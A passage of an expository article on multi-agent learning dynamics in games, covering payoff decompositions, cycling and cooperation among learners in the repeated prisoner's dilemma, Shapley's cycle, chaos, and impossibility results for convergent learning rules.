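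In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) separate out a game's nonstrategic component, the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the other player does. This component doesn't affect the players' incentives or the Nash equilibria, but it can determine whether an equilibrium is good or bad.

We find this component in the prisoner's dilemma by averaging a model's payoff over its own two actions. The average is 4 if the other model cooperates and 0.5 if it defects. After we subtract these averages, mutual cooperation gives each model −1 and mutual defection gives each 0.5. Each model still gains the same amount by switching actions, so naive learners follow the same path, but it now leads to the outcome that is better for both. Mutual defection is harmful in the original game only because each model's defection lowers the other's average payoff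 by 3.5 points, and a naive learner's gradient doesn't include that loss.

### Two ways to isolate rotation

Shared and opposed payoffs don't correspond exactly to running away and rotating. The zero-sum part of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, contains no rotation, because defecting gains a model 2.5 points whatever the other model does. Researchers have developed two more precise splits, one for the Jacobian and one for payoff tables.

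Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian at each point into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. In our model these are

| | Effect of raising x | Effect of raising y |
|---|---|---|
| **First model's gradient** | −a + 0 | s + k |
| **Second model's gradient** | s − k | −a + 0 |

where the first term of each entry belongs to the symmetric part and the second to the antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, they call it a Hamiltonian game, after the equations for a physical system that conserves energy. In any such game, as in matching pennies, learning conserves the squared length of the joint update field. One of the methods for damping rotation, symplectic gradient adjustment, uses only the antisymmetric part.

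Splitting the Jacobian into symmetric and antisymmetric parts is different from splitting the payoffs into common-interest and zero-sum parts. In our model, half of each player's damping comes from the common-interest payoffs and half from the zero-sum ones, but all of it is in the symmetric part of the Jacobian. A zero-sum game also doesn't have to be Hamiltonian. Letcher and colleagues give an example in which one player minimises x² + y² by changing x, and the other minimises −(x² + y²) by changing y. The first player moves x to 0 and the second moves y away from 0. Neither affects the other's gradient, so the learning dynamics don't rotate.

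The other split works on the payoff table of a game with finitely many actions. Candogan and colleagues first remove the nonstrategic component, then divide the rest into a potential part and a harmonic part. In a harmonic game where players have equal numbers of actions, the gains and losses from all possible single-player switches sum to zero at every outcome. In matching pennies, for instance, the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. Every harmonic game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player plays all of their actions equally often.

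The formula for the potential and harmonic parts resembles the split into common-interest and zero-sum parts, except that any advantage an action has regardless of the other player's choice goes into the potential part. For the prisoner's dilemma, this correction removes everything from the zero-sum side, so the harmonic part is zero.

Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes illustrates the correction. Suppose paper wins 3 from rock, rock wins 6 from scissors, and scissors wins 9 from paper. This game is zero-sum but not harmonic. Its harmonic part is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 6 for every win. The potential part adds 1 to a player's payoff for rock or scissors and subtracts 2 for paper, and the nonstrategic part is the remainder.

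*A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) connects this split to learning. Under the replicator dynamic, play converges in potential games, while in harmonic games almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The paper also proves that learning in a harmonic game always conserves some quantity. In matching pennies, one such quantity is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the two players' probabilities of playing heads.

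The ordinary test for a potential game, which checks whether the Jacobian is symmetric, can fail for the replicator dynamic. For example, a single player choosing between actions that pay 0 and 1 is in a potential game, because the player climbs its own payoff, but the Jacobian of the replicator dynamic for the two probabilities isn't symmetric. Legacci and colleagues get around this in their proof by changing the measure of distance so that a given change in a probability counts for more when that probability is small. With this measure, the replicator dynamic is steepest ascent on each player's own payoff. In harmonic games, it then preserves the volume of any set of starting points, so the set can't shrink to a single attracting point.

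The two splits therefore suit different tasks. The Jacobian split works for any smooth payoffs, including those of neural networks, but it describes one point at a time and can depend on how we parametrise the policies. For example, if we write each probability in matching pennies as a logistic function of a weight and follow the gradient in those weights, the game is no longer Hamiltonian away from the centre, although the learners still travel in closed loops. The harmonic split depends only on the payoff table, but it needs a finite list of actions. Letcher and colleagues called finding a method for both settings an open problem, and Legacci and colleagues regard their result as a partial answer.

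### How much rotation is too much?

Most games have both a potential and a harmonic part. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) measures the balance by dividing the size of the potential part by the sum of the two sizes. The result is 1 for a potential game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 0 for a harmonic game, such as matching pennies. Battle of the sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places, scores 0.94.

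For a two-action game whose mixed rest point is at (½, ½), the measure equals |s| / (|s| + |k|), and learning switches from moving to the edges to circling when the measure is exactly 0.5.

For larger games, the team generated a million random payoff tables of each size and sorted them by this measure. They then ran a discrete relative of the replicator dynamic on samples of the games that had a strict pure equilibrium, meaning an outcome where either player would do worse by switching alone. Learning rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in games above 0.6. The team also blended the potential and harmonic parts of several auctions and contests in varying proportions. In each game, learning began to converge at the proportion where a strict pure equilibrium appeared, and this threshold differed between games.

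Random games with more actions had lower scores on average, possibly because the harmonic part makes up a larger share of the dimensions as actions are added. Candogan and colleagues show that with h actions per player, the potential part has h² − 1 dimensions and the harmonic part has (h − 1)², which is 3 against 1 for two actions and 99 against 81 for ten. Language models have vastly more possible outputs, but their payoffs aren't random, so we can't infer that they will usually cycle. The economic games show how much a game's structure matters. First-price auctions scored fairly high and learning converged, but it didn't converge in all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay and each player knew the other's valuation.

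The score is also only a rough guide to any single game. The unequal rock-paper-scissors game has a potential part, but the replicator dynamic still doesn't converge from a typical start. The potential part merely moves the equilibrium from equal probabilities to ½ rock, ⅓ paper and ⅙ scissors.

### What cycling requires

Smooth learning in the single-round prisoner's dilemma leads both models to defect, so if two models alternate between cooperation and defection, something about their situation must be different. One possibility is that their incentives are asymmetric, as when a monitor gains by inspecting if a worker cheats, and the worker gains by cheating if the monitor doesn't inspect. The two interaction terms then have opposite signs, as in matching pennies. Unequal payoffs alone don't cause alternation, because both models still end up defecting if defection is the better reply for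 each.

Additional actions can produce cycles even in a symmetric game, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Repeating the game has a similar effect, because a model that can respond to earlier rounds has many more policies than always cooperating or always defecting. Noise can also move a pair of models to a lower value of φ, which smooth learning never does. In the stag hunt, it can move the pair from one peak of φ to the other. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has only one peak, so a little noise only makes the models' behaviour fluctuate near mutual defection, and a return to cooperation needs some other cause.

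## When do learners alternate between cooperation and defection?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model can choose whether to cooperate based on the other's earlier moves, which can help a pair that has learned to defect return to cooperation.

### Why repetition allows cooperation

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, the discount factor. A payoff in the next round then counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, so a higher δ means more patient players.

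A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects forever. Against this policy, steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, while defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which gives δ ≥ ½. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, needs more patience because its punishment is milder. Against it, a player can defect once and then return to cooperation, which earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Cooperation therefore requires 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ ⅔.

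Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, but there are many others. Under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, nearly any pair of average payoffs can come from a Nash equilibrium, as long as some pattern of play produces it and each player gets more than it can guarantee itself. In our game, each player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. So there is an equilibrium in which the first player defects in every fourth round and the second always cooperates, for averages of 3.5 and 2.25. If either departs from the pattern, the other defects from then on. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) stress in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium learners will reach.

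### Policies that remember one round

A policy could depend on the whole history of play, but researchers usually study memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each previous outcome, plus one for the first round. Some well-known examples are:

| Policy | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
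|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When both players use memory-one policies, the probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the last one. For example, the chance that mutual cooperation continues is the product of the two players' probabilities of cooperating after mutual cooperation. We can use these products to calculate how often each outcome occurs, and hence the average payoffs.

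After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. Even if mistakes are rare, in the long run the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes, with an average payoff of 2.25. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, note that two grim-trigger players end up defecting almost all the time, while two win-stay, lose-shift players recover. Both defect in the round after the mistake and then cooperate again.

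The tit-for-tat players alternate within a game while their policies stay fixed. Learners can also alternate because training changes their policies, and this depends on how strongly each policy responds to the other player's moves. Wolfe and Plotkin study policies that react only to the other player's last move. Let r be the other player's probability of cooperating after cooperation minus its probability of cooperating after defection, so that r is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always cooperating or always defecting. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, each extra act of cooperation loses the player c and gains it rb on average from the other player's response. A naive learner's gradient therefore points towards cooperation exactly when r > c/b. In the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, c is 1 and b is 3, so r must be above ⅓.

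A naive learner's gradient does not push it to keep its policy responsive to the other player's actions, even though that responsiveness makes cooperation beneficial for the other player.

### Galla's three strategies

Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, turns this problem into a small model with two fixed learners. Before each game of ten rounds, each player chooses between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. The payoffs per round are 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, and using tit-for-tat costs 0.8 per game because it is more complex. A tit-for-tat player facing a constant defector, for example, earns 0.1 once and 1 nine times. After the cost, that makes 8.3 over the game, or 0.83 per round. The first player's average payoffs are:

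| First player's strategy | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

If the other player uses tit-for-tat, the best reply is to always cooperate, which saves 0.08 per round. If the other player always cooperates, the best reply is to always defect, which earns 5. Cooperation breaks down because, once both players use tit-for-tat, neither needs to punish the other, so both drift towards always cooperating, which can't punish defection.

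The best reply to constant defection is to defect, so a pair that only followed best replies would keep defecting. The pair can return to cooperation only if tit-for-tat becomes more profitable than defection. If the other player mixes only these two strategies, this happens once that player uses tit-for-tat more than about 10% of the time. Anything that keeps the probability of tit-for-tat above that level can therefore bring the pair back to cooperation.

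The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses among three strategies at random: always cooperate (37.6% probability), always defect (9.9%) and tit-for-tat (52.5%). Each player earns about 2.71 at this equilibrium, compared with 1 under mutual defection.

### Memory loss

In Galla's learning rule, each player keeps a score for each strategy. At every update, the player multiplies each old score by 1 − λ and adds what that strategy would have earned against the other player's play, even if the player didn't use it. The player then chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). The number λ is the rate of memory loss, and β measures how strongly the player responds to its scores.

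With no memory loss and small steps, this is the replicator dynamic. Memory loss shrinks the differences between scores, which pulls the probabilities towards one third each. This pull has the same effect as a reference penalty for moving away from a starting model that uses all three strategies equally, so memory loss acts as damping.

Galla found that the outcome changes as memory loss increases:

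- With little memory loss, both players end up close to always defecting.
- With somewhat more, that outcome still attracts some starting points, but others lead to a cycle around an unstable mixed point.
- With more still, the mixed point attracts, and the pair spirals into it.
- With very high memory loss, the mixed point moves towards equal use of all three strategies.

Memory loss stabilises the mixed point by making the real part of the Jacobian's eigenvalues negative. Without memory loss, the eigenvalues for players who start with identical policies are about 0.02 ± 0.24i, so the pair slowly spirals away from the point. Memory loss subtracts λ/β from the real part and also moves the point a little. At λ/β = 0.1, the eigenvalues are about −0.06 ± 0.28i and the pair spirals towards the point. The players then use constant cooperation 31% of the time, constant defection 16% and tit-for-tat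 52%, and each earns about 2.55. If they start close enough to this point, both players earn much more with some memory loss than with perfect memory.

The step size, β, matters here too. With the eigenvalues above, the formula for the largest safe step gives about 1.4. Galla kept λ/β at 0.1 and raised β in stages from 0.01 to 6. As β increased, the mixed point lost its stability, and a cycle appeared around it and grew.

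### Cycles that noise keeps going

The calculation so far assumes that each player knows the other's exact probabilities. Galla let each player estimate them from a batch of N observed choices. In one experiment with β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and N = 10, the players' probabilities kept oscillating for as long as the simulation ran. With exact probabilities, the pair would circle the mixed point about once every 230 updates and get about 70% closer to it with each loop.

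Sampling errors keep pushing the pair away from the mixed point. The pair spirals back each time, but new errors arrive before it settles. It responds most strongly to disturbances that match its own speed of rotation, so random errors produce fairly regular swings between strategies.

The size of these cycles is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the batch size, so they become ten times smaller if the batch grows from 10 to 1,000. A limit cycle keeps its size as the noise disappears, so repeating a run with much larger batches can help us tell the two apart. Averaging over runs would be a mistake, because cycles that are out of step cancel. This happened in Galla's average over 100 runs, which closely followed the path without noise.

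Noise can also change which strategy is most common. With very little memory loss, players with large batches mostly defected, while those with small batches mostly used tit-for-tat.

These results depend on the players scoring strategies that they didn't use. Galla also tried a rule that gave those strategies less weight. The cycles persisted when the weight was moderately reduced but disappeared below some threshold. When unused strategies had almost no weight, the players could settle on a single strategy. Policy-gradient training of language models is also noisy, but it reinforces only sampled outputs, so we can't assume that two language models would cycle in the same way.

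### Learners that estimate values

Much recent work on the repeated dilemma uses Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the long-run value of each action and mostly chooses the one with the highest estimate. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes three regions of learning rate and discount factor, in which two such players show high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection.

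Q-learners can cycle between cooperation and defection even without memory of past moves. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two fixed learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one run with a discount factor of 0.8, the players started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They cooperated for about two million steps before cooperation collapsed and lasting oscillations began.

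The oscillations arise because a learner rarely updates its estimate for an action it rarely takes. Suppose the second player mostly defects:

1. Its estimate for cooperation is out of date, but a few updates eventually bring it close to its estimate for defection, and the player starts to cooperate more.
2. This raises the first player's payoffs. The first player updates its estimate for defection more often than its estimate for cooperation, so it defects more.
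3. The second player's payoffs fall, and because it defects often, its estimate for defection falls quickly. It therefore cooperates even more.
4. The first player is now the one that mostly defects, and the process repeats with the roles reversed.

In the team's model without sampling noise, the only fixed point has both players cooperating about 23% of the time. This point is attracting when the discount factor is below about 0.75. Above that, a limit cycle appears around it. This is consistent with the earlier result that smooth gradient learning can't cycle in the single-round dilemma, because a Q-learner doesn't follow the gradient of its current payoff, and its value estimates contain information that its action probabilities don't show. The players reach the cycle only if they start with different policies. Identical players converge to the fixed point, so self-play could hide the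 cycle.

Q-learners that remember the previous round can reach more durable cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed two fixed learners in a game where a cooperator gives up c and the other player receives b. Mutual win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor δ is greater than c/(b − c). Tit-for-tat is not stable for any δ, because exploration occasionally produces defections. Against tit-for-tat, a patient player then does better by always cooperating than by retaliating, and an impatient one does better by always defecting. In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, players who started with constant defection learned win-stay, lose-shift. Sampling noise again shrinks in proportion to the square root of the batch size, but here it helped the players escape from defection.

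This route to cooperation isn't available at payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 and then 1, and both players then cooperate again. Steady cooperation earns 3 in each of those two rounds, which is the same total, so defecting once is better if later payoffs are discounted at all.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, ask a different question about two fixed learners with one round of memory. Their players take a random action with a constant probability ε, so they never settle permanently and keep switching between pairs of policies. What matters is the share of time they spend in cooperative ones. The researchers reason that a pair stays longer in an equilibrium if its estimates must change more before a player's preferred action changes. Comparing win-stay, lose-shift with constant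 defection gives a critical discount factor:

δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

where T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs. At 5, 3, 1 and 0 the result is at least 1.5. No discount factor can be that high, so the formula predicts mostly defection. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, the critical value would be about 0.67 with very rare exploration and 0.85 with ε = 0.1.

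The formula is a heuristic and leaves out some factors, such as differences in the size of the fluctuations. The researchers tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with up to 200 million rounds per run. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

### Evolving populations

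Many of the best-known cycles of cooperation and defection come from population models, which track how common each strategy is as successful ones spread by reproduction or imitation. Baek and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players in which new strategies appeared as rare mutations. When strategies were deterministic and could respond only to the other player's last move, the population tended to move from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to constant cooperation, and back to defection. This is the same sequence as in Galla's model, but here mutation and selection drive it. When players could also respond to their own last move and cooperating reduced their payoff only slightly, win-stay, lose-shift did best.

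A population's policies can also cycle without cooperation breaking down. Geng and colleagues let a population of learners choose among 100 reactive strategies. The learners moved from constant defection through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation but forgives some defections. They then cycled indefinitely among generous tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and a reversed form of tit-for-tat that cooperates mainly after defections. Cooperation stayed close to 100% during this cycling, and average payoffs were near those of mutual cooperation.

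Wolfe and Plotkin's main result also concerns a population, but its members learn by gradient ascent instead of copying each other. They simulated 2,500 learners, each of which updated against the whole population at once. When all the learners had the same learning rate, they learned to defect. When learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the learners reached generous tit-for-tat. In both cases the learners first stopped forgiving defections. But when rates varied, the slowest learners lost less of their tendency to return cooperation, and enough of them stayed responsive that the rest gained by cooperating.

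Varying the learning rates may not help two models cooperate. In populations of ten, it produced cooperation in only some runs. Random noise in the updates also led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

### When selfish learning is itself unstable

So far the learning rule has stayed the same while the policies changed. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) lets the learning rule change too.

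The first analysis pairs two fixed learners that use memory-one policies. A selfish learner tries a small random change to its policy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started with constant defection never stopped defecting.

The team then replaced one of the two selfish learners with one that considers both payoffs. It mostly keeps changes that raise the total when the payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most of these pairs learned to cooperate, even though the other learner was still selfish. From mutual defection, the new learner begins to cooperate occasionally because this raises the total. It also starts to cooperate more after the other player cooperates, and eventually cooperation becomes the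 selfish learner's best reply. Both aims are necessary, since a learner that aimed only to raise the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish learner exploited it. A learner that aimed only to equalize payoffs reached equal but low ones.

The researchers also modelled a population in which learning rules spread according to how much they earn after a given number of learning steps. Below about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over. Between about 20 and 60 steps, either rule can win, depending on which is more common at the start. From about 60 steps, the alternative rule takes over even if it starts rare. "Unstable" here means that a rule that earns more in the long run can displace selfish learning in a population, even though a pair of selfish learners can remain at mutual defection indefinitely. Selfish learning survives in some other games, mainly those in which two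 selfish learners already tend to reach the highest total payoff.

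## Is there a learning rule that always converges?

Whether two learners settle has so far depended on both the game and the learning rule. If one rule settled in every game, we wouldn't have to analyse each game separately. An early candidate was fictitious play, from about 1950, in which each player records the other's past actions and plays the best reply to the whole record. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that many people expected such learning to lead to Nash equilibrium until 1964, when Lloyd Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which it doesn't.

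### Shapley's cycle

Shapley defined his game by inequalities between payoffs, so many payoff tables fit it. One is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both players get −1 for a draw. Both players want to avoid draws, but their interests in who wins are opposed. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player plays every action a third of the time and gets 0 on average.

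Suppose the first player is playing rock and the second paper. The first is losing, so it eventually switches to scissors. The second is now losing and eventually switches to rock. Continuing in this way takes the pair through all six outcomes that aren't draws:

rock–paper → scissors–paper → scissors–rock → paper–rock → paper–scissors → rock–scissors → rock–paper

Each switch takes longer than the last, because the player responds to its whole record. Say the first player has just switched from paper to rock, with the other playing scissors. Its score for scissors trails its score for rock by the combined length of the previous two stays. While the other keeps playing scissors, rock gains 1 per round and scissors loses 1, so the gap grows by 2 per round. Once the other switches to paper, the gap shrinks by only 1 per round. If tₙ is the length of the nth stay, then

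tₙ = 2tₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₂ + tₙ₋₃

In the long run, each stay is about 2.55 times as long as the one before, and each loop is about 273 times as long as the one before. When a stay ends, it makes up about 61% of all play so far, so even the average behaviour never settles. In the continuous-time version of matching pennies, by contrast, the stays keep the same length, so each new stay is a smaller share of all play and the average converges to the equilibrium.

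Both players do better in Shapley's game when they cycle. Their payoffs then add up to 1 in every round, compared with 0 at the equilibrium, and each player's running average payoff eventually stays between about 0.28 and 0.72.

The same cycle attracts learners who follow the replicator dynamic. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under this dynamic exactly when it is stable under a continuous-time version of fictitious play. Two models that learned this way would spend most of their time playing almost deterministically. If they stayed near one pair of actions for 1,000 updates, they would stay near the next for about 2,550 and the one after that for about 6,500.

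Self-play would hide this instability. Under the replicator dynamic, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −0.5 ± 0.29i for deviations that both models share and +0.5 ± 0.29i for differences between them. Self-play with identical prompts allows only shared deviations, so the model settles at the equilibrium, draws a third of its games and earns 0. Two separate models can differ, so they spiral away from the equilibrium.

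### Why three actions allow chaos

When each model has two actions, the pair's policies can be represented as a point moving in a square. If the learning rule gives one direction of movement at each point, two paths can't cross, which severely limits where a path can go. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, from the early 1900s, such a path in continuous time approaches a rest point, a cycle, or a chain of rest points connected by paths. With three actions each, each policy needs two numbers, so the pair moves in four dimensions, where paths can pass around each other without meeting.

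The theorem doesn't cover large steps, which can produce chaos even with two actions. It also doesn't cover learners with extra internal variables, such as a Q-learner's value estimates.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, found chaos in a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. In the zero-sum version, whether the learning path was simple or chaotic depended on where it started. In versions that weren't zero-sum, they found temporary chaos. Memory loss damped the cycles in Galla's three-strategy game, but *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, the follow-up to the 2002 paper, found limit cycles and chaos among learners whose memory decayed.

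Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random games with 50 actions per player to see how common such behaviour is. The learners used the same rule as in Galla's game and knew each other's probabilities exactly. Galla and Farmer varied the memory loss and the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). Learning usually converged when the game was nearly zero-sum and memory was short, but usually failed to converge when payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. The most complicated chaos appeared at a correlation of about −0.6 with very long memory, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why.

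In their most complicated example, an action could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become likely. Some runs followed an irregular path for a long time before collapsing to a fixed point, so a long unstable run doesn't prove that a pair will never settle. The results describe typical random games, and a prisoner's dilemma is far from random. With only two players, we can often analyse the actual game instead. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) show in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

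### Learners who ignore each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no uncoupled learning rule always converges to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if each player's update depends on everyone's current policies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Naive learners are uncoupled. The players may otherwise learn in any way, and don't even have to try to increase their payoffs.

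The theorem covers deterministic, smooth, continuous-time rules with no memory beyond the current policies. It applies to families of similar games that each have a single Nash equilibrium. To succeed, a rule must reach that equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family, and all eigenvalues there must have negative real parts. For certain games, no uncoupled rule succeeds in any family that includes all sufficiently similar games.

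Matching pennies illustrates the main step of the proof. When both models mix at an equilibrium, each model's probabilities make the other indifferent. The first model's equilibrium probability p\* therefore depends only on the second model's payoffs. For any p near ½, we can adjust those payoffs slightly so that (p, ½) becomes the equilibrium. If a rule always converges, its updates must be zero there. But the first model's update doesn't depend on the second model's payoffs, so it must also be zero at (p, ½) in the original game. Since this holds for every p near ½, the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The same argument makes the second diagonal entry zero. The eigenvalues then add up to zero, so they can't both have negative real parts.

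Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs cover a three-player variant of matching pennies and a game in which two players each choose a point in a disc. They note that the zero diagonal also arises for other games with fully mixed equilibria, if the family of games is suitable.

How much the theorem matters for two particular models depends on the game. It is no obstacle in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where naive learners already reach the equilibrium. It matters more for a monitor and a worker whose only equilibrium is mixed. A reference penalty may still make such a pair settle, but usually somewhere between the equilibrium and the starting models. The theorem doesn't forbid this, because that point isn't the game's equilibrium.

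Relaxing the assumptions also helps. Uncoupled rules can converge in special families such as zero-sum and potential games, and *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies rules that use randomness. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) gives each learner extra internal variables. For any game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, some such uncoupled gradient rule reaches that equilibrium from nearby. But each of these rules fails in some other game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. A developer could therefore tune a rule to one game but couldn't expect it to work in every other.

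### Learners who know everything

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allow the rule to use both players' payoffs. They still find a game in which no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges in the sense they require:

| | Second player's action 1 | Second player's action 2 | Second player's action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player's action 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
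| **First player's action 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **First player's action 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

This game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs. For example, when both players play action 1, either could switch to action 3 without gaining or losing anything. Because of these ties, the Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

The result uses a strong definition of convergence based on chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if the pair can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. The definition requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the Nash equilibria, which excludes any other resting place or cycle. The proof uses topology. Because the loop of equilibria has a hole and the space of all policy pairs doesn't, a continuous rule can't bring the whole space onto the loop, just as we can't press a rubber disc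 onto its own rim without tearing it. Some starting points must therefore end up elsewhere.

Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the ties, so two particular models are unlikely to face this exact game. The researchers also prove a version for approximate equilibria, which holds for a range of games around this one. But that version only excludes rules whose chain recurrent points are exactly the approximate equilibria, so it doesn't exclude a rule that converges to just one of them.

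Similar loops can arise without ties in a payoff table. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which two players each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, with payoffs that are quadratic in those numbers. The points where neither player can improve to first order by a small change form a six-sided loop plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning rule that stays put at all of these points can make the whole set both stable and attracting from every starting point. This result covers standard gradient methods, including those with momentum, but not random or discontinuous rules, or rules that converge to one selected point.

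### Convergent rules that nobody can compute quickly

For games without such ties, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes two convergent rules. The simpler one picks a Nash equilibrium and moves the pair straight towards it from wherever they are. The other divides the space of policies into regions around the equilibria and steers the pair towards the equilibrium of the region it is in, with adjustments that keep the movement continuous.

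The problem is that the players must already know an equilibrium. No known method finds one in time polynomial in the size of the game. Finding an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class can't be solved in polynomial time.

Biggar and colleagues show that even a single step of the straight-line rule is this hard to compute. Each step identifies a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give a polynomial-time method for finding equilibria on a given line. Anyone who could compute the steps quickly could therefore find an equilibrium quickly. A fast version of the other rule would have a similarly unlikely consequence.

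They conjecture that every rule that converges in all games has this problem, unless all PPAD problems are easy. So far they have proved only part of this. A convergent rule whose steps are easy to compute can't also have an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step, unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different are equal. The full conjecture is harder to prove because a rule might need exponentially many steps, even if each is easy to compute. They also show that one common proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at chosen points, is unlikely to work, because an adversary can answer every query in a way that fits a convergent rule without revealing where the equilibrium is.

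This hardness doesn't matter when two models choose only between cooperating and defecting, because we can find the equilibria by hand, but it could matter when their actions are whole texts.

### What the preference graph predicts

Even without a universal rule, we can often predict where learning goes in a particular game by drawing its preference graph. Each combination of actions is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a single player can make that switch without lowering their own payoff. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys this tool. A node with no outgoing arrows is a Nash equilibrium. More generally, a sink equilibrium is a group of nodes all reachable from one another, with no arrows leading out of the group.

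In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, arrows lead from mutual cooperation to the two outcomes where one player defects, and from there to mutual defection, the only sink. The stag hunt has two sinks. In matching pennies, all four outcomes form a cycle.

In the graph for Galla's three-strategy game, cooperation breaks down along a path of arrows from mutual tit-for-tat to mutual defection. Every other outcome also has a path to mutual defection, so mutual defection is the only sink. In *What preferences can - and cannot - predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) prove that in games like this, mutual defection is the only attractor of the replicator dynamic that contains no other attractor. This fits Galla's finding that players with little memory loss mostly end up defecting. The graph doesn't include memory loss, so it can't predict the cycles that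 appeared when Galla increased memory loss.

In our version of Shapley's game, the six outcomes without draws form a sink equilibrium. Each has exactly one outgoing arrow, to the next outcome in the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that any cycle that forms a sink equilibrium attracts the replicator dynamic, whatever the exact payoffs.

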